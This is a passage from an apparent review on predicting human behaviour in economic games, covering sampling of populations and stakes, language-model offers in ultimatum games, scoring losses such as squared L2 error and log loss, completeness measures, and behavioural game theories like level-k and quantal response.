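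How much this matters depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, American adults outside universities behave much like students. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, students give 20% to 30% of the money on average and most often give nothing. Other adults in industrialised societies give 40% to 50% on average and most often give half. A model fitted to students' dictator-game choices would predict too little giving by these adults, although students might be an adequate sample for predicting ultimatum offers.

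An Evonomics essay on this research argues that the games measure norms for brief cash dealings with strangers, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. Low offers therefore do not necessarily mean that a population is selfish. For example, a Machiguenga player's offer to an anonymous partner is poor evidence of how that player treats a cousin.

### What the experimenter decides

After recruiting people, an experimenter assigns them roles, and each role reveals something different. A proposer's offer reflects both generosity and fear of refusal, but a dictator's offer can't be refused. A responder's choices show how much someone will give up to reject a bad offer, but only if they receive bad offers. The Aché accepted every offer, but only two were for 20% or less, so their choices reveal little about how they would treat low offers. Some of the field researchers made up low offers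 to fill this gap, a deception the team later decided to avoid. How people get their roles also affects their play. When students compete in a quiz to become the proposer, proposers offer less and responders accept lower offers.

Repetition has little effect in some games and a large effect in others. Playing the ultimatum game repeatedly, with feedback on one's own results, changes offers by only 1% or 2% of the sum, whereas contributions in the public goods game fall towards zero. One-shot choices reflect the habits and expectations people bring with them, while later rounds also reflect what they have learned. Feedback makes later rounds harder to interpret, because a player who switches from cooperating to defecting after seeing the results could be learning or varying at random. Without feedback, learning is a less likely explanation.

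The money used in a game can also affect how people play. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake Size Effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game Offers*, excluded experiments with hypothetical money from their review. Participants in those experiments lose no money by answering carelessly, and studies disagree about whether they answer as they would for cash. They also note that proposers offer less when the responder does not know the total, and that people give away less in the dictator game when they have earned the money. A model trained on how people share money an experimenter has just given them may therefore overestimate how much they will give from their wages.

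Experimenters also decide whether to tell players that they face a machine. A responder who turns down $2 in order to punish a greedy proposer has nobody to punish if a program made the offer. When players don't know they face a machine, their choices measure how they treat what they take to be a person, rather than how they treat machines. The bargaining data that Shapira and colleagues used are of this kind, because participants saw only an ordinary name. Developers of an assistant that negotiates openly as an AI need data from players who knew they faced a machine.

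### A benchmark with one population and one range of stakes

Many economists expected people to care less about fairness when more money was at stake. Andersen and colleagues tested this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They worked in villages in north-east India, where low wages made very large stakes affordable. Each of 458 pairs divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum was less than two hours' wages and the largest about 1,600 hours'.

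Studying how people respond to low offers requires many such offers, so the instructions encouraged proposers to offer little. The instructions explained that a responder who wanted only money should accept any positive amount, and that the smallest possible offer would then earn the proposer the most. The average offer fell from 24% of the sum when the sum was smallest to 12% when it was largest.

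Refusals became rarer too. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of offers when 2,000 rupees were at stake, but only one of 24 at 20,000. With so few offers, the true refusal rate at 20,000 rupees could be as high as about 21%. Even 12% of that sum was worth nearly 200 hours' wages, so it is not surprising that almost everyone accepted.

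It is less clear that offers generally fall as stakes rise. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at different stakes and found almost no effect. The difference in average offers was 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 in the dictator game. In one of the studies they review, Slonim and Roth varied the sum by a factor of 25 in Slovakia and found no effect on offers. But few experiments have used more than $100, so an effect at very high stakes remains possible. The decline in India could depend on the size of the sums, the villages or the instructions.

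Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten language models, all now superseded, nearly the same instructions. Each model made about 300 offers for each sum. The villagers were playing for cash, while the models only read about it. Three of the models show how varied the results were:

| Sum in rupees | Villagers | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
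|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 200 | 17% | 44% | 37% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 43% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 12% | 42% | 14% | 0.1% |

(These are the paper's names for the models, but the identifiers it lists for the first two belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average and the villagers offered 19%, so the model was far too generous by this benchmark. Its average would have been an almost perfect match for the usual student average of 40% to 45%. However, students do not normally read advice to offer as little as possible, so the two benchmarks differ in their instructions as well as their populations. A score against either one cannot show how well the model predicts people in general.

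Opus 4.1's average offer of 20% is close to the villagers' 19%, but its offers rise and fall as the stakes increase, while theirs fall steadily. The villagers' average also gives more weight to the 20-rupee games, which 201 proposers played, than to the 20,000-rupee games, which only 24 played. Giving each sum equal weight, as the models' average roughly does, lowers the human figure to 17%. Polachek and colleagues also tried a sum of 200,000 rupees, at which GPT-5.1's average offer rose again to 48%. With that sum included, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of the ten models whose offers fell each time the sum increased, but it offered almost nothing.

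All the prompts began with a request to respond as a human. In a second version, Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the model answered, which raised the offers of seven of the ten models. Using regression, they estimated that Opus 4.1 offered about 40% with the repeated request, close to students' offers and more than twice the villagers' average. They did not specify which humans to imitate. The models may have relied on well-known experiments, since DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentions that proposers usually offer 30% to 40%.

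Polachek and colleagues also had the models play a dictator game. People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but only half of the models did. Andersen and colleagues had not run a dictator game, so there is no figure from the same villages for how large the difference should be, and other studies report different sizes. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 12 published experiments, including a 1994 study in which ultimatum offers exceeded dictator offers by 1.58 standard deviations. Two later studies that the paper cites as support put the difference at about 0.4. A model that reproduced the later figure would do badly on a test that used the original one.

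### Laboratory and platform data

Laboratories and online platforms usually provide different parts of the evidence a predictor needs. In a typical one-shot experiment, many people face the same situation but each makes only a few choices, so researchers can estimate the share of a population that picks each action. A chess site may hold thousands of moves by one player, but after the opening most positions are new. Researchers can learn a player's habits from such records, but can rarely observe how often a group would choose each move in a given position. To estimate this, they have to pool similar positions or rely on a model to generalise between them.

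Both kinds of sample are self-selected. Laboratory volunteers have agreed to spend an hour on an experiment for a modest payment. Platform users chose the game, and those who kept playing supply the most data. If people who lose badly tend to quit, experienced players will look better than beginners partly because the weakest beginners have quit. Platforms also tend to match people with opponents of similar strength, so there may be few records of how a weak player responds to a very strong one.

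Filtering can narrow the population further. Experimenters exclude people who fail a comprehension test, and chess researchers often discard moves made when a player was nearly out of time. Both rules remove choices that are harder to predict and may reveal little about how people reason. But a deployed system will also have to deal with confused customers and hurried players. A model tested only on filtered data may do worse on them, so researchers should report how many choices each rule removed and, where possible, test the model on those choices too.

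### How many people per game

Suppose 30 people play a game once and half of them cooperate. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the population's true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.09

Here p is the rate of cooperation and n is the number of people. With 30 people and an observed rate of 50%, the population's rate could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower, and a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. Quadrupling the sample to 120 people only halves the standard error.

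An error of this size can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the true cooperation rate is 50%, and one model predicts 50% while the other predicts 60%. The second model looks more accurate whenever at least 17 of the 30 people cooperate, which happens 29% of the time.

Testing on more games helps because sampling errors partly cancel. Suppose different people play each game, the true rates are near 50%, and models are scored by squared error. On average, a model that is always 5 points off scores 0.05², or 0.0025, higher than a perfect model. The standard deviation of this difference across games is about 2 × 0.05 × 0.09, or 0.009. It takes about 50 games for the average difference to be twice its standard error. If the model is only 1 point off, it takes about 1,300. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a perfect model from one that is always 1 point off, even with the 1,001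 lottery problems mentioned earlier, which had about 30 people each.

A larger sample does not correct for choosing the wrong population. With 10,000 students the standard error would be half a point, but the estimate would still describe only students. Similarly, the 300 answers that Polachek and colleagues collected from each model for each sum measure that model's average precisely, but they are not equivalent to answers from 300 different people.

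Repeated choices by the same people also tend to contain less information than the same number of choices by different people. In the repeated matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used, 195 people made 20 decisions each, or 3,900 in total. Suppose the correlation between any two decisions by the same person is 0.2. The variance of the overall cooperation rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, times what it would be if all the decisions were independent. The 3,900 decisions therefore estimate that rate only as precisely as about 810 independent ones would. Researchers who compare models on such data can account for this by resampling people, keeping each person's decisions together, when they calculate the margin of error.

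## Scoring predictions against human choices

Suppose 100 people play a one-shot game with two options, and 60 choose A. Model X predicted that 60% would choose A, and model Y predicted that everyone would. X's prediction matched the group exactly and Y's was badly overconfident, but Y scores as well as X or better on some of the most common measures.

In the formulas below, q(a) is the probability a model gave action a, and s(a) is the share of the sample that chose it. For a single person, y(a) is 1 for the action they chose and 0 for the others. Σ means the sum over all actions.

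| Measure | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-choice accuracy | s(a) for the action with the highest q(a) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error rate | Σ s(a) × (1 − q(a)) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Log loss | −Σ s(a) × log q(a) | 0.67 | infinite |
| Brier score | average over people of Σ (q(a) − y(a))² | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Squared L2 error | Σ (q(a) − s(a))² | 0 | 0.32 |

Higher is better for accuracy. The other four are losses, so lower is better.

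### What each measure rewards

Top-choice accuracy is the share of people who chose the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Chess researchers call it move-matching accuracy. X and Y tie because both gave A the highest probability, and a model that gave A 51% would tie with them too. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) criticises accuracy for such ties. It also notes that when researchers record only one person, and that person makes an uncommon choice, a wrong model can beat a perfect one. This second problem affects any score based on one choice. Scoring many people's choices averages it out but does not remove the ties.

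The error rate is the chance that an action drawn at random from the model's forecast differs from the choice of a randomly chosen person in the sample. A model can always lower this rate by moving probability to the most common action, which is why Y does better than X.

Log loss depends only on the probability that the model assigned to what each person did. With natural logarithms, a choice forecast with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one forecast with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Y's loss is infinite because forty people chose B, to which Y had assigned a probability of zero. Many papers instead report the log-likelihood, which is the log loss multiplied by the number of people, with the sign reversed. X's log-likelihood is about −67.

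The Brier score and squared L2 error both use squared differences. The Brier score compares the forecast with each person's choice and averages the results, while squared L2 error compares the forecast with the share of the whole group that chose each option. Suppose 60% of people choose one option, 40% choose the other, and the forecast gives exactly those percentages. Summing the squared differences over both options gives a squared L2 error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.48.

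Correlation needs more than one game. If qᵢ is the forecast share choosing A in game i, sᵢ is the observed share, and q̄ and s̄ are their averages over all the games, the correlation is

r = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where Σ now means adding up over games. Correlation rewards forecasts only for rising and falling with people's choices, so the earlier forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% score perfectly against true rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. Their average squared L2 error, however, is 0.23, almost twice the 0.12 of a model that always says 50%.

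Correlation can still show whether predictions capture differences between people, which measures of closeness miss. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tests digital twins of survey respondents and calculates a correlation across people for each question. Twins that all give roughly the average answer will be close to most people, but the correlation will show that they do not capture who is above or below average.

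### Five requirements for a loss

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, tried to settle from first principles which loss researchers should use. They proposed five requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Closer to the sample:** if one forecast is nearer than another to the observed shares, it must get a lower loss. "Nearer" means that at least one probability moves towards the observed share without overshooting it, and none moves away.
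- **Closer to the population:** the same must hold on average over new samples when "nearer" refers to the population's true probabilities.
- **Only shares matter:** the loss must not depend on the order of the observations or on how many there are.
- **Data move closer:** if the forecast stays the same and the observed shares move towards it, the loss must fall.
- **Zero for a match:** a forecast that equals the observed shares must get a loss of zero.

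These are meant to be weak requirements that few people would dispute. They do not say, for example, whether 55% or 66% is the better forecast of 60%, since the two err in opposite directions. Most common losses still fail at least one:

| Loss | Closer to the sample | Closer to the population | Only shares matter | Data move closer | Zero for a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | no | no | yes | no | no |
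| Mean absolute error | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Log loss | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Brier score | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Squared L2 error | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between forecast and observed shares without squaring them. Half of this sum is the total variation distance, which *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) uses to compare simulated populations with real ones. In small samples, the forecast with the lowest expected error can differ from the true share. If two-thirds of a population defects and ten people play, that forecast is 70%, because seven defectors is the median result. The difference shrinks as samples grow, so it matters much less for a large survey than for an experiment with ten people per game.

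A less accurate forecast can get a better (lower) Brier score. If a model forecasts that 60% of people will choose A, and six out of ten do, its Brier score is 0.48. If nine out of ten do, the forecast is off by 30 percentage points, but the score falls to 0.36 because a group that mostly agrees is easier to predict. Squared L2 error, which compares the forecast with the actual shares, rises from 0 to 0.18.

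Squared L2 error passes because each term depends only on the gap between a forecast and an observed share. Closing a gap lowers the loss, whether the forecast moves or the data do, and the loss is zero when there are no gaps left. To check the requirement about the population, let p(a) be the true probabilities and n the number of people sampled. The expected loss is then

Σ(q(a) − p(a))² + (1 − Σp(a)²)/n

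The second part comes from sampling and is the same for every model, so on average the forecast closer to the population gets the lower loss.

Under this formula, a model can predict a population perfectly and still score above zero. If 60% of a population cooperates and 30 people play, a forecast of 60% gets an average loss of 0.48/30, or 0.016. With an unlimited sample, a forecast would have to be off by about 9 percentage points to get the same loss. Researchers who want zero to mean a perfect forecast of the population therefore need to estimate the part of the loss that comes from sampling and subtract it.

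d'Eon and colleagues do not claim that squared L2 error is the only acceptable choice. They prove that a whole family of losses meets the five requirements, and recommend this one because it is the only member already in wide use. They also call the last requirement the most subjective.

### Training a model and reporting its quality

Log loss and the Brier score are scoring rules, which score a model's prediction against each person's choice separately and then take the average. Both are proper, meaning that a model gets its best score on average by forecasting the true probabilities, so they are suitable for training. They are also convenient because a program can process one choice at a time without first calculating the share of people who chose each option in each game.

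For models tested on the same data, the Brier score and squared L2 error always differ by the same amount, which is 0.48 in the opening example. Both measures therefore rank the models in the same order, and X beats Y by 0.32 on both. However, the Brier score alone does not show how close a model is to perfect, because a score of 0.48 could come from a perfect model or from a poor model of a more predictable game.

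d'Eon and colleagues prove that every scoring rule has this kind of problem. No scoring rule always improves when the data move towards the forecast, and none that rewards forecasts for being closer to the sample can also give zero for a match. The reason is that a scoring rule treats each person as if they were the whole sample. A forecast of 60% is imperfect for someone who chose A and more so for someone who chose B, so the penalties cannot average to zero. The recommendation is to train with a scoring rule if that is easier, but to report a loss such as squared L2 error. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, did report it when they compared neural networks on 366 games.

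This advice helps only if several people faced the same situation. When only one person faced each situation, as in most chess positions and multi-round bargaining, the observed share of the chosen action is 1, and squared L2 error is the Brier score. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements about interpreting the error value matter little in such cases.

### The case for likelihood

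In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared theories of human play on 142 games using likelihood, the probability that a model gave to all the recorded choices together. They rejected accuracy because it takes account only of the action a model rates most likely, and they wanted correct probabilities for all the actions. If a model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and people choose them 60 and 40 times respectively, its likelihood is 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰.

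The standard statistical argument for scoring models by likelihood is that, if one of the candidate models generated the data, the likelihoods contain all the evidence in the data about which one it was. d'Eon and colleagues reply that this condition rarely holds for simple theories of behaviour, which are all wrong to some degree. Researchers then have to decide which wrong model is closest, and the answer can depend on the loss function they use.

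Forecasts of exactly zero are the hardest to score. In 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody took, so each equilibrium's likelihood was zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added some chance that a player picks at random, which they estimated from the data. d'Eon and colleagues object that such changes add an important parameter and leave the original theory untested.

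Two versions of the traveller's dilemma illustrate the problem. In this game, two players each claim an amount of money, and whoever claims more pays a penalty. The equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim. When the penalty was high, 76% of participants did so, but when it was low, only 8% did. The equilibrium's error rate is 24% in one version and 92% in the other, but its log loss is infinite in both.

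Log loss severely penalises a model for underestimating rare actions, which is sometimes appropriate. Suppose 1% of responders refuse an even split and a model predicts 0.01%. Its squared L2 error is 0.0002, about a twenty-fifth of the 0.005 it would get for predicting 55% when the true rate is 50%. But underestimating the refusals raises the log loss by 0.036 over a perfect forecast, about seven times the 0.005 added by the 5-point error. A negotiator who would be ruined by a single refusal should therefore prefer log loss, while someone who needs only the overall split between acceptances and refusals can ignore the rare refusals.

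Likelihoods are also easy to misread because they multiply the probabilities of all the choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that their pooled data were about 10⁹⁰ times more likely under one theory than under random play. But if a model gives each choice 1.02 times the probability its rival does, the ratio reaches about 10⁸⁶ after 10,000 choices. A huge ratio is therefore strong evidence that one model predicts better, even though its advantage may be small. Averaging the log-likelihood over people avoids this confusion.

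A flexible model can score well on any measure by memorising the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore estimated each theory's parameters on some games and tested it on others, rotating them so that every game was used for testing. An earlier version of their work split the choices at random, so the same game could appear in both the estimation and test data. They consider splitting by game a stronger protection against memorisation.

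### The best achievable error

X forecast the group perfectly but could not predict which 40 people would choose B. Any model that receives only the rules of the game has the same limitation. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use the term "irreducible error" for the error that remains in the best possible forecast. They point out that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise, but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth.

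A poor score can have two causes, as Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. If the model missed a pattern in the information it receives, a better theory would help. If that information does little to predict the choice, researchers need to measure something else, such as who is choosing or how the experimenter worded the problem.

The limit depends on the model's inputs. In the earlier example of a population that cooperates 60% of the time, a model that receives only the rules can do no better than a Brier score of 0.48. Adding each person's past choices could lower the limit to 0 if the same 60% of people always cooperate, but it would stay at 0.48 if each person has a 60% chance of cooperating every time.

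When many people have faced each situation, researchers can estimate the limit on predictive accuracy with a lookup table. The table lists the average response to each situation in one part of the sample, and researchers test these averages on the rest. The table contains no theory of behaviour, but with enough data, no forecast based on the same inputs can do much better.

Fudenberg and colleagues used this method on an experiment in which people made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random. The task was to forecast the eighth flip from the first seven. There are 128 possible openings, and the 21,975 sequences supplied about 170 examples of each on average. People do not imitate coins well, so the lookup table could beat a constant forecast of 50%, but only slightly. Its squared error was 0.2441, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. (These errors count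 only one of the two outcomes, so they are half the size of the Brier scores above.)

### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues define completeness as the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive forecast, such as equal probabilities for all actions. In the opening example, this forecast has a Brier score of 0.50, and the best achievable score is 0.48. A third model, which forecasts that 55% will choose A, scores 0.485. Its completeness is (0.50 − 0.485) / (0.50 − 0.48) = 0.015/0.02, or 75%. The same model would seem to have removed only 3% of the baseline's error if it were measured against a perfect score of 0.

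Squared L2 error gives the same answer here, because the constant difference between the two measures cancels out, but accuracy gives a different one. All three models predict A, so each is correct for 60% of people, and no prediction based on the rules alone can do better. Measured by accuracy, all three models, including Y, are therefore 100% complete. Completeness corrects for how predictable people are, but not for a badly chosen loss, so d'Eon and colleagues recommend combining it with a loss that meets their requirements.

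The coin flips and a second experiment show how misleading raw errors can be. In the second experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount they considered as good as playing each of 50 lotteries. The theory in the lottery row is cumulative prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. The theory in the coin-flip row is that people expect streaks to reverse.

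| Task | Baseline error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next coin flip | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| Value of a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |

Most of prospect theory's squared error of 67.38 comes from people valuing the same lottery differently, so no new theory based on the prizes and probabilities alone could improve much on it in these data. More information about the students could reduce the error. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and built a separate lookup table for each group. The error for the other lotteries fell to 55.45, although this figure comes from a smaller test set. The coin-flip theory, by contrast, leaves most of the predictable pattern unexplained.

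### When the limit is only an estimate

Lookup tables need data from many people per situation. On average, a table built from n people has a Brier score 1 + 1/n times the best achievable one. With 30 people and a true rate of 60%, the expected score is 0.48 × 31/30 = 0.496, barely better than the baseline. If researchers took this for the best achievable error, the model that forecasts 55% would appear to be 0.015/0.004, or 375%, complete. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same problem when they used only a tenth of their coin-flip data, as the table's error rose to 0.2592, worse than always forecasting 50%. With at least 80% of the data, the error levelled off near 0.244, which suggests that the full sample was large enough for a reasonable estimate.

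For smaller samples, researchers can train a flexible learner, such as a neural network, which pools information from similar situations. This works even if each situation occurs only once, but the learner may miss some patterns. If it does, its error is higher than the lowest achievable error, and theories look more complete than they are. If a network's error were 0.482 in our example, the 55% model's measured completeness would rise from 75% to 83% (0.015/0.018).

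In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) use a neural network's performance as the upper limit for matrix games. Their best theory-based model reached 97% completeness, where 100% means predicting as well as that particular network. A better network would lower every model's completeness even if the models and data stayed the same. They also average two versions of completeness, one based on squared error and one on the share of variance explained, so their percentages are not directly comparable with figures based on one loss. Liang suggests varying the amount of training data to see how much a flexible learner would gain from more.

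Researchers who score models by correlation face a similar problem and often call the limit a noise ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates a range for it. The upper end comes from comparing each participant's judgements with the average of everyone who saw the same faces, including that participant. This overestimates the ceiling because each person's own answers help to predict them. The lower end comes from the same comparison with the participant left out of the average. A large gap between the two would show that the sample is too small to locate the ceiling.

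These estimates can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), Maier, Gruaz and colleagues examined four common estimators for brain recordings and found that existing methods put the ceiling too low in various settings. Brain recordings have different kinds of noise from choices in games, so the results may not carry over directly. But if the ceiling for game choices were also too low, a model would seem to have less room for improvement than it has.

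### Flexible theories and different people

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits randomly generated behaviour. Liang describes a scale from 0, for a theory that can fit any pattern, to 1, for one that fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. A common version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, so its high completeness on these lotteries is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, though still a good reason to use it to predict behaviour in them.

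*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measures how well theories predict without being fitted to the new data. The method draws parameters from the range considered plausible in earlier studies, rather than choosing the ones that best fit the sample. On lotteries over gains from the Zurich experiment, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had after fitting. Expected utility, an older theory in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, kept 85%, though its completeness after fitting was lower. Disappointment aversion theory kept only 3%, so almost all of its apparent success came from fitting.

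Einsiedler also shows that how to score a theory depends on whether it describes one typical person or a varied population. Suppose half of a group values a lottery at $10 and the other half at $20. For a theory of a typical person, the best forecast under squared error is $15, and the differences between people count as noise. For a theory of the population, the best forecast gives equal probability to $10 and $20, and a confident forecast of $15 is wrong about everyone. The baseline also changes from the middle of the possible range to an even spread across it. When Einsiedler scored the theories as descriptions of populations, neither expected utility nor disappointment aversion could produce as much variation as the students' answers showed.

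## Predicting play with theories of strategic reasoning

A player in a game has to decide what the outcomes are worth, as a person choosing between lotteries does, but also has to guess what the other player will do, while that player is guessing too. Nash equilibrium assumes that both players guess correctly and then respond perfectly. Behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that tries to predict how people actually play, drops one or both of these assumptions. Its main theories are short procedures that predict play from a table of payoffs, with only a few parameters to estimate from data.

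The theories disagree about the following game, which two players play once without communicating:

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 10 for Row, 3 for Column | 2 for Row, 6 for Column |
| **Row picks B** | 6 for Row, 4 for Column | 5 for Row, 5 for Column |

Column earns more from D whatever Row does. A Row player who notices this picks B, for 5 points instead of 2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore B and D, so Row never plays A in equilibrium. But A offers the highest payoff in the table and a higher average than B, so a real Row player might well pick it.

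### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k theory assumes that people think only a few steps ahead:

1. A level-0 player picks each option with equal probability.
2. A level-1 player assumes that the other player is at level 0, and picks the best response.
3. A level-2 player assumes that the other player is at level 1, and so on.

A level-1 Row player thinks C and D are equally likely. A is then worth 6 on average and B is worth 5.5, so this player picks A. A level-1 Column player picks D. A level-2 Row player expects D and picks B, and Row players at every higher level also pick B.

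Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assumed instead that someone who thinks k steps ahead expects to meet a mixture of people from all the lower steps, not only the step just below. The number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, so the average alone determines the share of people at each step. If the average is 1.5, 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one and the rest take more. A two-step Row player then believes that 40% of Column players choose at random and 60% pick D, so the chance of C is 20%. That makes A worth 3.6 and B worth 5.2. Everyone who takes two or more steps picks B, everyone who takes one picks A, and the random players split evenly, so 45% of Row players choose A.

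Camerer and colleagues report that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games, but Wright and Leyton-Brown dispute this. Their paper gives two ranges for the average in their pooled data, 0.51 to 0.59 and 0.70 to 0.76. With an average in either range, the theory predicts that about 60% of Row players choose A.

### Adding noise

Without errors, level-k theory says that every level-1 Row player picks A, although A is better by only half a point. Quantal response replaces this with a probability. People usually pick the better option, and they make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. With two options, the usual formula is the logistic one:

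p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU is an option's expected utility, its average value given what the player expects the other player to do. The noise parameter η measures precision, so a higher value means less noise. At η = 0 the player is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high values the player almost always picks the better one.

With η = 1 and no risk aversion, the forecast for level-2 Row players takes three calculations:

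1. A level-1 Row player sees a difference of 0.5 in favour of A and picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%.
2. A level-1 Column player values C at 3.5 and D at 5.5, and picks C with probability 1/(1 + e^2), or 12%.
3. A level-2 Row player expects C 12% of the time. A is then worth 2.95 and B is worth 5.12, so the player picks A about 10% of the time.

Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players choose noisily, but it doesn't assign them levels of reasoning. Each player's choice rates are a noisy response to the other's, so players make errors but have correct beliefs about how often others do. At this equilibrium in our game, Row picks A 17% of the time and Column picks C 21%.

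| Theory | Row players who choose A |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% |
| Level-1, no noise | 100% |
| Level-2, no noise | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 45% |
| Level-1, η = 1 | 62% |
| Level-2, η = 1 | 10% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, η = 1 | 17% |

These theories are related. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer show in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a broader theory in which players choose noisily and underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs.

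Many versions also include risk aversion, which makes each extra point worth a little less than the one before. A common formula for the utility of x points is U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α, where a higher α means more risk aversion. Setting α to 0.1 lowers the predicted share of noisy level-1 Row players choosing A from 62% to 46%, because B is safer. The cognitive hierarchy predicts almost the same share, 45%, without noise or risk aversion. If 45% of real players chose A, this game could not distinguish the two theories, so researchers compare them over many games.

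### What the older experiments support

On the data that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, the theory that predicted best overall combined payoff-sensitive noise with a limited number of reasoning steps. Of the theories that did not combine them, those with payoff-sensitive noise but no fixed limit on reasoning predicted better on five datasets, and those with limited steps but cruder errors predicted better on five others, including the pooled dataset. The combined theory had five numbers to estimate, but Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a version with only two, the precision and the average number of steps, predicted play in new games better. They also estimated that about a third of people behave like level-0 players, whereas many researchers assume that almost none do.

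*Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2019) used an easier task, predicting the most common choice in each of 86 laboratory games with three options per player. Level-1 was right in 72% of the games. A decision tree, a machine-learning method that sorts games by a series of yes-or-no questions, was right in 77%. Fudenberg and Liang then examined the nine games that the tree got right and level-1 got wrong. In one, an option paid 40, 100 or 0 depending on the other player's choice, and another paid 45, 50 or 21. The first has the higher average, so level-1 predicted it, but 81% of people chose the second. Adding risk aversion to level-1 accounted for this kind of choice.

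Players' choices may remain noisy even when researchers know their beliefs. Colman, Kölle and colleagues (2019) compared people's choices in one-shot games with their stated values and beliefs. Only just over half of the choices were best responses, even though the experiment guided people through the decision in a structured way. Allowing for risk aversion made little systematic difference in this study. Risk aversion could still change the most common choice in a few games without explaining most individual errors.

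### Testing the theories on 2,416 games

Experimenters had designed many of the older games to make a point, so a theory could predict play well in those games and poorly in others. Zhu and colleagues had a computer generate 1,208 two-by-two games with whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. People played each game from both sides, which gives 2,416 decision problems. Every game had at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Zhu and colleagues also reduced the share of games in which a player has an option that is better whatever the other does, because random generation produces many such games.

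They recruited 4,900 people in the United States through the website Prolific, and 4,673 completed the experiment. Each played 20 different games, with a new anonymous opponent every time and no feedback until the end, so the 93,460 choices show how people play before they have learned from feedback. The stakes were low, since a point was worth one cent and only one randomly chosen game counted towards the bonus.

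Zhu and colleagues compared the models in ten rounds of cross-validation, each time testing every model on a random tenth of the games held out from fitting. The neural network that set the upper limit on completeness predicted the share of people choosing A from the eight payoffs, with no theory built in. Zhu and colleagues also built hybrids, in which a network uses the payoffs to set a theory's parameters separately for each game, and the theory's formulas then turn those parameters into a prediction.

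| Model | Set by a network for each game | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | nothing | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | nothing | 0.1625 | 24% |
| Level-1, noise, risk aversion | nothing | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level-2, noise, separate belief about the other's noise, risk aversion | nothing | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Level-1, noise, risk aversion | own noise | 0.0145 | 91% |
| Level-2, noise, separate belief about the other's noise, risk aversion | own noise and belief about the other's | 0.0109 | 96% |
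| Mixture of levels 0 to 3, with the same additions | both kinds of noise and the mixture | 0.0096 | 97% |
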